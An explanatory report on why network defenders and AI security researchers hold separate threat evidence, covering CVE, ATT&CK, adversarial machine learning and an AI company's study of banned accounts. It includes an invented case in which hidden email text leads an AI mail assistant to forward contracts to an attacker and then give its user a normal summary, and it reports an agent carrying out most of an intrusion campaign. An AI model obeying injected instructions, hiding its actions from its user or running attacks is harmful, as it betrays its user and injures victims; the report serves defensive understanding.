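# Network defenders and AI security researchers: why their threat evidence is separate, and the attempts to combine it

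## What are the two kinds of threat, and who studies each?

Artificial intelligence (AI) can be the tool used in a computer attack, the target, or both. In an AI-enabled attack, the attacker uses AI, such as a language model that drafts fraudulent emails or runs part of a break-in, and the target can be anything. In an attack on an AI system, the target is a model, its data, or the software and agents built around it. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a mail account.

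Two groups of specialists study these threats, and each mostly studies one kind. Network defenders, who protect organisations' computers and networks, gather much of the evidence on AI-enabled attacks, alongside AI companies' own misuse investigators. AI security researchers, many of whom trained in machine learning, do most of the research on attacks against AI systems.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps defend US government and infrastructure networks. On 30 November 2026, it warned of AI-enabled attacks in which attackers use language models to automate stages of an intrusion, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA had responded to numerous such incidents, though it gave no count. It said the attackers use the same methods and exploit the same flaws as before, but faster and at larger scale.

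Government bodies draw much the same line between the two threats. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a guide to AI and cybersecurity, the *Cyber SI Profile*, with separate headings for the cybersecurity of AI systems, AI-enabled attacks, and defenders' own use of AI. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order has told federal agencies to write in place of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, slides for a NIST workshop that May, describe AI as the object when someone attacks an AI system and as the subject when someone misuses AI or it malfunctions.

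An AI agent can also malfunction and cause an incident with no attacker, by taking significant actions that nobody ordered and that breach its operator's limits. US agencies now call this an "SI control incident".

### What network defenders do all day

The task lists in the NICE Framework, the US government's catalogue of cybersecurity jobs, give a reasonably accurate picture of the work.

A security operations team monitors the network with sensors that raise an alert when, for example, an office computer starts sending data to an unfamiliar address in the middle of the night. An analyst then works out whether the alert points to a real problem. DoD's *511 Cyber Defense Analyst Career Pathway*, a US Defense Department guide to the job, has the analyst check alerts against recorded traffic and write daily summaries of network activity. If a problem looks real, the analyst tells the incident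 responders its history, status and potential impact.

The incident responder then takes over the case. The tasks CISA lists include triage (deciding what needs attention first), determining how far the intrusion has spread, copying disks in a way that preserves them as evidence, and collecting whatever the intruder left behind. The responder follows the case from detection to resolution and then prepares an after-action review.

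A threat-intelligence analyst studies many cases, including ones handled by other people. CISA's *Knowledge of threat intelligence principles and practices* describes the job as collecting, analysing and circulating assessments of threats, and developing indicators that help others keep up with them. The product, threat intelligence, is evidence about attackers, their methods and their targets in a form that others can act on.

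Much of that evidence comes in two forms, indicators of compromise and techniques. NIST's *Indicator of Compromise* defines an indicator as a trace suggesting that an attack is imminent, under way or already past. Examples are the network address from which an intruder logged in and the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A technique is a named method that attackers use, such as phishing, which means sending a message that tricks someone into giving up a password or opening a harmful file. Indicators become outdated quickly, because an attacker can rent a new address in minutes. Techniques last longer, so defenders keep catalogues of them. The best known is ATT&CK, from the US non-profit MITRE.

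Network defenders' evidence normally starts with an actual incident. A typical case file contains the victim, the date, some traces of the attack and sometimes a guess at who did it.

### What AI security researchers do all day

A machine-learning security researcher usually starts with a model, not a victim, and asks what an attacker could make it do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's standard survey of the field, sets out the assumptions a researcher has to fix first, which cover the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The goal may be to make the system unavailable, make it give wrong answers, or extract private information. An attacker who controls some training data can mount different attacks from one who can only send the model questions. In a "white-box" attack, the researcher assumes the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its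 training data. Few real attackers do, but the assumption tests a defence against the worst case. In a "black-box" attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can often only submit inputs and read the results.

The researcher then builds the attack, measures how often it works, and publishes. Someone else proposes a defence, and the cycle starts again. Much of this literature is about four attacks.

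Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives the wrong output. The usual example is a stop sign with small changes that lead a vision system to classify it as a speed limit sign.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training, when the attacker plants or alters the data the model learns from. For example, if a spam filter learns from incoming mail, anyone who sends that mail can influence what it learns. Vassilev and colleagues date the discovery of poisoning against spam filters to 2008.

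Model theft, or model extraction, means copying a model without its owner's consent. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes an outsider who sends many inputs to a public service, studies the outputs and infers how the model behind it works. For example, a rival could submit thousands of made-up applicants to an insurer's pricing model and train a copy on the quotes. Developers legitimately do something similar with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, so the difference is mostly permission.

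Prompt injection is an attack on systems built on language models. These models take in their instructions and the material they are working on through the same channel, as text, so attackers can hide instructions in the material. For example, a shopping assistant might recommend a fraudulent product because a web page it read contained an invisible line telling it to. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection when the instructions come from a third party, and they point out that the person harmed is often the system's own user.

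This evidence is experimental. It shows that an attack works under stated conditions, and it can do so years before any criminal tries it. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that results from different papers routinely cannot be compared because the field lacks reliable shared benchmarks, and that new defences often look strong until someone tries an attack their inventors had not foreseen. Researchers have been building common tests, such as AgentDojo, which measures how easily an agent can be diverted to a malicious task by instructions hidden in the data its tools return.

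The two groups overlap somewhat. One of Vassilev's co-authors, Hyrum Anderson, works at Cisco, a network-equipment company. But each group tends to exclude what it considers the other's job. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that host AI to the ordinary cybersecurity literature. Kiribuchi and colleagues assume that ordinary protections are already in place, so they don't cover the theft of a model file by someone who breaks into a server, even though the model's owner would consider that an attack on an AI system.

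### Vulnerabilities and incidents

Both groups also use some general security terms, which *Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2025) defines as conventional cybersecurity does. A weakness is a type of fault that someone could exploit, such as web forms that pass whatever a visitor types straight to a database. A vulnerability is a weakness in a particular system, such as that same fault in the March release of one company's payroll program. The public CVE system has given known software vulnerabilities their own identifiers since 1999, though how well it suits AI is disputed. An attack is a threat that someone carries out.

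An incident is an occurrence that actually or potentially jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system. An outsider may see what they should not, something may be altered or stop working properly, or people may be unable to use it. An attack that a defender stops halfway still counts, because the definition includes potential harm.

The two groups also differ in their terms. Where network defenders say "confidentiality", AI security researchers tend to say "privacy", which Vassilev and colleagues note covers the theft of a model's inner workings as well as the exposure of personal data. The meaning of "incident" also varies. Bieringer and colleagues count incidents found in security tests, where nobody was harmed, while Raunak and Cihon define incidents of AI misuse and malfunction by the harm they caused.

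### An invented incident

Suppose an intruder wants a mid-sized manufacturer's supplier contracts. The example is made up, but every step is possible with current tools.

1. The intruder asks a commercial chatbot to write an email that appears to come from a supplier with a question about an invoice. The chatbot also writes a second paragraph, which the intruder sets in white letters on a white background. It tells any AI assistant that reads the message to find emails with contracts attached and forward them to an outside address.
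2. The email reaches a clerk in the accounts department, who uses an AI mail assistant. The assistant has permission to read the clerk's mailbox and to send messages.
3. The clerk asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The assistant processes the whole email, white letters included.
4. The assistant forwards eleven contracts to the outside address and then gives the clerk a normal summary.

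Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could prompt a model inside an email program to forward messages to the attacker's inbox, and how a similar prompt could spread itself to everyone in the user's contact list.

The company's security operations team has a reasonable chance of noticing the outgoing mail, because analysts look for things like eleven attachments sent to an address that nobody at the company has written to before. A responder could trace and block the fake supplier's address, and a threat-intelligence analyst could share it and the destination address as indicators of compromise. Other companies might then find the same addresses in their mail logs.

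The cause would be much harder for them to see. The intruder stole no password and installed no malicious software. The messages left from the clerk's own account, through a program authorized to send them, so the obvious suspect is the clerk. Participants in NIST's May 2026 workshop reported that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and logins may not capture prompt injection at all, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. They also warned that an AI system can respond differently to the same conditions, so a responder who feeds the email to the assistant again may see nothing happen. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published for the workshop, Robert Saul, who manages the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, argued that every phase of standard incident response needs rethinking when the target is a model or an agent.

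An AI security researcher given the same email and assistant would see the cause within minutes. The researcher would run the attack a few hundred times, reword it, try it on other assistants and report a success rate, then probably give advice about design. Since no current defence stops every prompt injection, Vassilev and colleagues suggest building systems on the assumption that some will succeed, for example by giving different permissions to the model that reads outside material and the model that can act.

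The researcher would not learn who sent the email, whether forty other firms received it, or where the contracts went. The researcher would not usually hear of the case unless somebody at the company recognised it as an AI problem and passed it on.

Both groups would probably miss that the intruder used a chatbot. A fluent email from a supplier looks the same whether a person or a machine wrote it. The chatbot's provider might find the request in its records if it knew what to look for. If the intruder had run a downloadable model on a private computer, no provider would have any record.

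The incident is also awkward to classify because it is both an AI-enabled attack, through the chatbot, and an attack on an AI system, the assistant. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, another set of slides from the NIST workshop, listed the roles AI can play in an incident. The agencies' working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident includes cases where an AI system is the victim but excludes those where AI helps someone write a better phishing email. The manufacturer experienced both. It did not have a control incident, even though an agent did something its user never wanted. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies treat an action that results from prompt injection as instructed by the attacker.

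### What people mean by "AI security"

The manufacturer's board will presumably ask its security chief for an "AI security" plan, and may get the wrong one. Cisco has listed six things that executives could have in mind when they use the phrase:

- protecting the company's models from attack
- using AI to detect intruders
- stopping company data from leaking to outside AI services
- keeping a model's output within acceptable bounds
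- complying with AI regulation
- defending against attackers who use AI

Only two kinds of security work, protecting models and defending against attackers who use AI, match the two kinds of threat in the mail-assistant incident. A board that wanted one could easily pay for the other, or for a compliance review, by mistake. Cisco warns that companies end up comparing security products that do different jobs.

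Cisco's remedy is to split the subject into five domains: Securing AI, AI for Security, AI Governance, AI Safety and Responsible AI. This helps, but none of the five names refers to attackers who use AI. A separate Cisco text, *The New Baseline for AI Security*, defines AI security as a matter of accountability and of protecting AI systems, which covers attacks on AI but not attacks that use it. AI security researchers mostly use the term in that narrower sense, and Bieringer and colleagues explicitly keep "offensive AI usage" apart from it. Even the narrower sense has uncertain boundaries. One reader commenting on Cisco's five domains asked which of them was supposed to include preventing prompt injection.

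## Why did the two communities develop separately?

Network defenders began pooling their records in the late 1990s. Academic research on attacking machine learning started a few years later with spam filters, then moved largely to image recognition. People have offered at least five explanations for why the two lines of work stayed separate, and some are more convincing than others.

### Network defenders build shared records

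In the late 1990s, two security products could report the same software flaw under different names. Comparing their results took a lot of manual work, according to the CVE Program. David Mann and Steven Christey of MITRE proposed a common list at a workshop in January 1999. A working group then wrote the first 321 entries, and the list opened to the public that September, according to the CVE Program's *History*. An entry lets two companies tell that they are discussing the same flaw, but it doesn't identify who is exploiting it. The list had passed 240,000 records by its 25th anniversary. MITRE's *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* reports that more than 400 organisations in 40 countries can issue records.

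In May 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on protecting critical infrastructure. The US government then asked each sector to set up an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for threats and vulnerabilities, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. Under the plan described in a Clinton administration white paper, ISACs would gather and analyse private companies' information, then pass it to industry and to a threat centre run by the FBI. For example, a bank might report an attack to its ISAC, which would remove the identifying details and warn the other banks. Banking, telecommunications and electric power already had ISACs when 19 information technology companies formed their own in January 2001, according to Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001).

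ATT&CK came later, from an exercise that MITRE began in 2010 on part of its own corporate network, in which one team imitated known intruders and another tried to detect them. The teams had no common vocabulary, so the group around Blake Strom made a spreadsheet of behaviour seen in real intruders, according to MITRE's *Threat-Informed Defense*. The first version dates from September 2013. MITRE published ATT&CK in May 2015 with 96 techniques, and it had 219 by April 2018, according to *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018).

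Strom and colleagues draw the catalogue's techniques mostly from publicly reported incidents, to keep out "theoretical techniques that are unlikely to be seen". They make some exceptions for published research on breaking into networks, because intruders have been known to copy it. But an attack that existed only in an academic paper about image classifiers would have had little chance of inclusion. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that relying on public reports has a drawback, because victims never publicly report the vast majority of incidents.

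### Researchers learn to attack machine learning

Research on attacking machine learning began close to network defence. Spam filters were among the first learning systems with determined opponents, and in the 2000s researchers studied how a spammer could reword a message to get past one. Vassilev and colleagues date poisoning attacks on spam filters to 2008. AISec, a workshop on AI and security that meets alongside one of the main academic security conferences, began the same year.

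Ling Huang and colleagues presented one of the first systematic accounts of the threats at the fourth AISec, in 2011. They sorted attacks by whether the attacker can influence the training data, by the kind of damage (wrong answers, an unusable system or leaked information), and by whether the attacker targets particular inputs or any inputs.

In late 2013, a few months after MITRE finished its first version of ATT&CK, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a picture too small for a person to see can make a deep neural network mislabel it. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. The finding made machine learning security a popular subject, according to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2022), which counts thousands of papers on it by 2022. It also brought in people who had never worked on spam or intrusions, and who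 saw the weakness at least partly as a puzzle about how neural networks work. The field got its own conference, SaTML, in February 2023.

### Different training and different conferences

One explanation for the separation is that the two groups learned different subjects and published in different places. Publishing in different places explains less than it seems to, because security conferences were also publishing research on attacks on machine learning and defences against them. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed the 2019 to 2021 proceedings of the four leading academic security conferences, and 88 of the 1,549 papers were on these topics, according to Apruzzese's slides for the first SaTML. Security conferences also publish surveys of this work, and *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) lists several from one of the four since 2021.

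The papers' subject matter better explains the separation. Of the 88 papers, 63% ran their tests on images and only 5%, or about four papers, on malware, phishing or intrusion detection, the problems security analysts work on. Most analysts presumably read none of the 88, because they don't get their news from academic proceedings.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites earlier research showing that universities teach students little about machine learning security. It also cites evidence that people confuse machine learning security with ordinary IT security, and so expect too much from ordinary protections.

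Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, tested whether people's backgrounds were associated with their concern about attacks on machine learning. They surveyed 12 professionals online, some of whom they recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Concern was significantly associated with education (p = 0.017) and work experience (p = 0.035) in security, but not with education (p = 0.101) or work experience (p = 0.056) in machine learning.

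Twelve people are too few to support the explanation that machine-learning engineers learn to build models and nobody teaches them to think about attackers, though the finding would fit it. The result for work in machine learning only just misses the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and one different answer might have changed that. Nine of the 12 had worked in security and ten in machine learning, so at least seven had done both, which makes it hard to treat them as two groups. The paper's text and table also contradict each other on whether education or work in privacy is associated with concern.

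Kakkad and colleagues gave 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University two hacking challenges. In one, the student feeds a bakery's chatbot bad training data until it misclassifies a popular cookie. Nine students had already learned about attacks on websites from such challenges, and one about attacks on machine learning. After the session, more students than before disagreed with the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The students were volunteers who liked security, and ten specialised in it, so the study is weak evidence of what machine-learning students know.

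### Attackers with unrealistic access

Many network defenders think the academic attacks are unrealistic, and this is the best-documented of the five explanations. The argument is mostly about gradients, which show how much a neural network's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker who has the gradient can find the pixels that most affect the output, alter them a little, and repeat until the model's answer changes. Computing the gradient exactly requires the model's internal parameters. An attacker without them can estimate it by sending the model many queries, or compute it on a similar model and hope the result carries over.

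According to Apruzzese's slides, several people from industry at a July 2022 research seminar in Germany said of this literature that "real attackers guess". To check this, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

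They then went to a security company whose commercial phishing detector uses image classifiers to judge what a web page looks like. In July 2022, among pages imitating the 40 most-copied sites, the detector flagged 9,174 as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that somebody might have designed to fool the model. The tricks were simple. Twenty-five pages altered the style of the imitated company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped something out. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading the text in a picture.

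The paper acknowledges that only the phishers could confirm how the pages were made. The sample also contained only pages that the detector was unsure about. A really good adversarial example would make the detector confidently wrong, so it would probably never reach an analyst. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers get by with simple tricks, but weaker evidence that none of them uses more sophisticated methods.

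Attackers have little reason to use the methods in most academic papers against a system like Facebook's spam defences. Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers of checks, which look for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, unusual behaviour and, last, forbidden content. Most academic attacks target only the last layer. An attacker who sent it thousands of test images would first have to get past the check for automated activity, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible.

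Researchers also measure an attack's effort by the number of queries it needs, which a criminal would find odd. In a 2021 contest to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed entrant used 608. But the winners were two people who finished on day 42, while the third-placed entrant was one person who finished on day 12. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see what their rivals did, so the gap in effort is smaller than it looks. Still, a criminal working for money would prefer the third-placed method.

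Defenders also weigh effort against benefit. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, asked in 2022 why he should prioritise adversarial examples when so many other, more common attacks already got past detection.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues measured the mismatch in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023). In a survey between April and July 2023, they asked 271 people who work with AI systems which parts of those systems an outsider could reach.

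- White-box evasion requires access to both the model and its inputs. Only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders had both.
- Of 16 poisoning papers, 13 assumed that the attacker could alter 10 to 30% of the training data. Fewer than 10.7% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources.
- Eight of 11 papers on black-box evasion needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents allowed a number in that range. Access tended to be all or nothing.

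Grosse and colleagues found that all six types of attack they studied were possible against some of the systems. The share of systems vulnerable to evasion rises from 4.1% to 34.6% if the attacker doesn't need access to the model's internals.

More recent work mostly repeats the point without adding new field evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on systems that detect network intrusions, relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that no real intruder is known to have used gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reasonably counters that an attacker without gradients could run much the same attack by trying random changes and keeping the best, which takes more attempts but still defeats the detector.

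The objection about access explains why network defenders largely ignored the field until about 2022, but it is a poor reason to ignore it now. Prompt injection doesn't require gradients or any knowledge of the model, and the intruder in the mail-assistant example needed only the clerk's email address.

### Different holders of the data

Each group also lacks what the other has. Security companies and large platforms hold the logs that show what attackers do, and they rarely share them with outsiders. Only 20% of the 88 conference papers tested a real machine-learning system, and most of the rest used standard public datasets. Apruzzese and colleagues could study live phishing because a company gave them its data, and three of the six authors worked at companies that deal with such attacks.

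The owners of AI models have reasons to keep quiet about attacks on them. Bieringer and colleagues point out that CVE works well for software that anyone can obtain and inspect, because other people can reproduce a reported flaw. With a private model, they may be unable to reproduce an attack unless the owner reveals the model or its data, which can be the company's most valuable property. Of the nine collections of AI incidents that Bieringer and colleagues compared, five relied on public material such as research papers and news reports, three took direct submissions, and one used anonymous reports.

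Unreported incidents explain why the evidence stayed separate better than they explain why the people did. Network defenders also face unreported incidents, and they built information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) partly to get around the problem. Companies that owned AI models had no comparable body in the 2000s or 2010s, and legal worries have also discouraged sharing.

### Job boundaries inside companies

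In many companies one team builds the models and another guards the network, so neither may deal with an attack on a model. For a well-known 2020 study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity companies, so the interviewees should, if anything, have known more than most about such attacks.

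All 28 organizations said that the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, 22 lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction puts the figure at 25 of 28.) One security analyst was mainly worried about targeted phishing and malware, and said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

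Security staff often assumed that well-known machine-learning toolkits were safe against attacks on models because large companies had released them. Organisations that rented their models as a service expected the provider to handle such attacks. Security staff also couldn't see much of what happened to the models, because the systems running them rarely produced records that their monitoring tools could read.

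Even when researchers and companies both thought about machine learning, they worried about different attacks. Kumar and colleagues asked each organisation which attack would hurt it most. Ten chose poisoning, and several of them probably had in mind Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post abuse within a day. Two chose adversarial examples, which are a form of evasion. Evasion was the subject of 52% of the conference papers that Apruzzese and colleagues counted.

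Several later studies found a similar lack of interest. Boenisch and colleagues, who questioned 72 machine-learning practitioners, took the title of their 2021 paper from a participant who had never thought about securing the models. Companies took attacks that use AI more seriously. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites a study in which 22 organisations considered 24 of 33 ways of attacking with AI to be significant threats. The studies questioned different people, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that a security team would worry about a new kind of attacker sooner than a new kind of target, because dealing with attackers was already its job.

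It is harder to tell how much the division of labour itself is to blame. At some of the organisations Kumar studied, the developer and the security person were on the same team, and at some they were the same person. Knowledge was generally low, so having developers and security staff work more closely together would not have fixed it.

The reverse gap, in security staff's knowledge of AI, remains in 2026. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with security operations staff, many of whom acknowledged that they do not understand what language models can do. Managers wanted to know who controls the use of these models in their teams. The interviews were about AI as a tool for defenders, so they don't show whether the interviewees could recognise an attack on an AI system.

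### The separate origins of AI safety

The last explanation involves a third group, AI safety researchers, whose field developed separately from cybersecurity. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), they originally worried about the long-term problem of keeping very capable future systems under human control. Safety in this sense is mainly about unintended failures, while security assumes an opponent.

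*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) discusses how the two fields differ over whether jailbreaks matter. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Someone focused on safety asks how much harm the jailbroken model can do, and in 2024 could answer that the harm was moderate. Someone focused on security considers any jailbreak a failure, whatever harm follows, because an attacker has got through a barrier. On this view, it is worth studying how to protect the barrier now, before models become more dangerous.

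Inconsistent vocabulary also causes trouble. In a 2023 post, *AI Security Has Serious Terminology Issues*, the security practitioner Joseph Thacker complained that "AI safety", "AI security" and "AI red teaming" meant different things to different people. Red teaming in ordinary security means playing the attacker against an organisation, but in AI it had come to mean testing whether a model would say something harmful. Some people now want to merge the two. Thacker thought the confusion made it harder to find the right research, apply for the right job or join the right online community.

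People who work between the two fields therefore spend much of their time explaining each field's concerns in terms the other uses. A safety researcher who wants to discuss losing control of an AI system has to get the attention of a security manager who has a ransomware warning to deal with and an audit next month. The manager may well agree that the risk is real, but nobody has made it part of the manager's job. A conversation that starts with data leaks or compliance is likely to get further.

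AI safety can't have caused the original separation, because it was a tiny field with little influence on either group in the 2000s, when spam-filter research was already under way. Once chatbots became popular, it probably brought in another set of people who used "AI security" to mean something else. AI safety and cybersecurity still overlap somewhat. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps the terms that occur together in peer-reviewed AI safety papers, and cybersecurity appears in one of the four clusters. The map may make the fields look closer than they are, because it misses a lot of the writing on long-term risks, much of which appears on blogs and forums.

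### How complete was the separation?

The two communities always had some people in common, because spam and malware attracted researchers who knew both subjects. In those areas the model is part of the defence. Anyone who studies how to fool a malware detector has to know how programs work, because changing a few bytes can stop a program from running, whereas changing a few pixels rarely ruins a picture. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, deals with this difficulty, because an attack is only useful if someone can make the calculated changes to a real program.

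Some people also carried results from one group to the other. Two of Apruzzese's co-authors, Hyrum Anderson and Kevin Roundy, presented the phishing study at the 2023 RSA conference, a large security industry gathering, according to Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* Bieringer's co-authors include employees of the security company Palo Alto Networks and Germany's federal cybersecurity office.

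The two communities' records were much more separate than their members were. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues asked researchers to register each new attack on machine learning in MITRE's ATT&CK framework, so that security analysts could see these attacks alongside conventional ones. By then CVE was 20 years old and ATT&CK had been public for almost five years, but researchers who discovered a new way to fool a model still had no agreed place to record it where network defenders would look.

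## What is known about attacks carried out with AI, and who holds the evidence?

AI companies and network defenders hold most of the evidence on AI-enabled attacks. The companies have records of what attackers ask their models to do, and the defenders have records of what reaches a victim. In the mail-assistant example, the chatbot's provider would have the request for a fake supplier email, the manufacturer would have the email itself, and neither would have any reason to contact the other.

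### What an AI company can see

The essay *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* compares six sources of evidence and rates AI companies' logs as the clearest and most detailed. An investigator can read an account's requests in order and see whether someone who began by asking about a company's website went on to ask for malware. If the attacker used an agent, the log usually includes the commands the agent ran.

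An AI company sees only the activity on its own service. It has no record of attackers who run downloadable models, and when an attacker splits the work between several providers, each has a record of only part of it. A company's logs also often end before the attack does, so it may know that someone produced working malware but not whether they used it. Intent can be unclear too, because security testers legitimately ask for many of the same things as criminals.

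The best-known case from this kind of evidence involves GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it considers Chinese and state-sponsored. In September 2025, Anthropic detected the group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations at once. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), it ran commands, exploited vulnerabilities, stole passwords and made tactical decisions, and needed people only at a few key moments.

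*The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, describes the campaign as apparently the first publicly known case of AI systems carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets by themselves, but notes that its real impact is unknown. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a later Anthropic study, reports that the group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. An AI company cannot easily establish how much damage followed, because most of the evidence is on the victims' networks.

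### What a victim can see

By contrast, a responder at one of those victims may be able to tell from the logs and leftover files how the intruder got in, what they took and when, but rarely whether a person or an AI was entering the commands.

Attacks carried out with AI can leave clues. A few malicious programs contact a language model while they run, and Google's analysts found one, LAMEHUG, that requests new code from a model during an attack. Code can contain traces of the AI agent that helped write it. Responders also look at speed, because an agent can try things faster than a person could type them. But speed alone is weak evidence, because attackers have used ordinary automated scripts for decades.

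*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* points out that responders don't investigate many incidents deeply enough to tell whether AI was involved, and that usually only the victim and perhaps a hired response company have the data. The essay also cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement.

### Why the two records rarely meet

AI companies organize their evidence by user account, while network defenders organize theirs by victim. Matching the two requires a detail that appears in both, such as the victim's name, a network address or a file's fingerprint. Attackers can easily prevent a match, even by accident. They may tell the model that the target is a practice system, or reach the chatbot from one address and the victim from another. Any edit to a malicious file changes its fingerprint, so the version in the chat log may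 not match the one on the victim's computer.

A company that holds both AI usage logs and evidence from attacks can compare them. Google, for example, runs the Gemini models and investigates break-ins for clients, so its analysts can check Gemini logs against malware from real incidents.

Attackers' mistakes are the other main opportunity to gather evidence. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a server that an attacker had left exposed, where Google's analysts found stolen data and a set of AI agents. The agents were connected to models from several sources, some of them running locally, so no single AI company could have seen the whole operation in its logs.

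Several recent finds involve ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses in a network. Its developer released it in July 2026 for authorised security testing. According to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, researchers at the security company Check Point got into the databases of ten badly configured copies. Amazon runs decoy servers, some of which imitate services that host language models. Between 3 October and 5 November, attackers' agents sent these decoys requests containing records of their own campaigns, according to Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*.

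This is very good evidence about particular attacks, because it shows the instructions and the results together. It presumably over-represents careless attackers.

### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

The largest published collection of evidence from an AI company is a June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues. It covers the 832 accounts with enough detail to study, out of those Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarized what each user had done and matched the techniques to the ATT&CK catalogue. The catalogue sorts techniques under 14 "tactics", which are an intruder's aims at different stages, such as getting in, avoiding detection or stealing data.

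This gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The table shows how many of the accounts used AI for some of the most and least common activities.

| Activity | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening the victim's security tools | 54.9% |
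| Moving from one compromised computer to others ("lateral movement") | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

Attackers probably use AI mostly to prepare, with only a small minority using it to work their way through a victim's network, though the gap may be smaller than it appears. Anthropic bans accounts when it catches them, so someone caught writing malware in the first week never gets the chance to ask for help with lateral movement in the third. Others may have written malware and never broken into anything.

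Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Over the same period, attackers used AI 8.9% more for finding accounts inside a network and 8.6% less for phishing. Guru and colleagues conclude that people with modest skills now use AI for work inside victims' networks that only a much smaller group used to attempt.

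The number of techniques an account used, a traditional sign for judging attackers, was a poor guide to its risk score. The correlation was only 0.27, so it accounts for about 7% of the variation. The least skilled users averaged about 16 techniques and the most skilled about 20. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more.

GTG-1002 stood out for the software it had built around the model, which let the agent carry out one stage after another without waiting for a person. Guru and colleagues call this software "scaffolding" and expect it to separate dangerous attackers from ordinary ones in future. ATT&CK has no entry for scaffolding, and Anthropic is discussing possible changes with MITRE.

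### How the risk score works

Security teams commonly calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × impact, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will do damage, because an attack with no target or no weakness to exploit does none.

Guru and colleagues instead calculate a score by adding the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm the user requested, and the actual or potential impact. They wanted the score to be useful even when one of these was missing or unknown, as is normal for an AI company.

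Suppose, for illustration, that each part runs from 0 to 1 and all three count equally. User A clearly intends harm and gets working malware from the model, but there is no known victim. User B scores near the middle on all three.

| | Threat profile | Model's contribution | Impact | Multiplied, out of 100 | Added, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 57 |
| User B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 12.5 | 50 |

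Multiplying ranks A last, while adding ranks A above B. Adding is clearly better for a company deciding which accounts to investigate, because A is the person it wants to find before there is a victim. Guru and colleagues give a similar example, and another of a beginner with no bad intent who accidentally produces a dangerous program.

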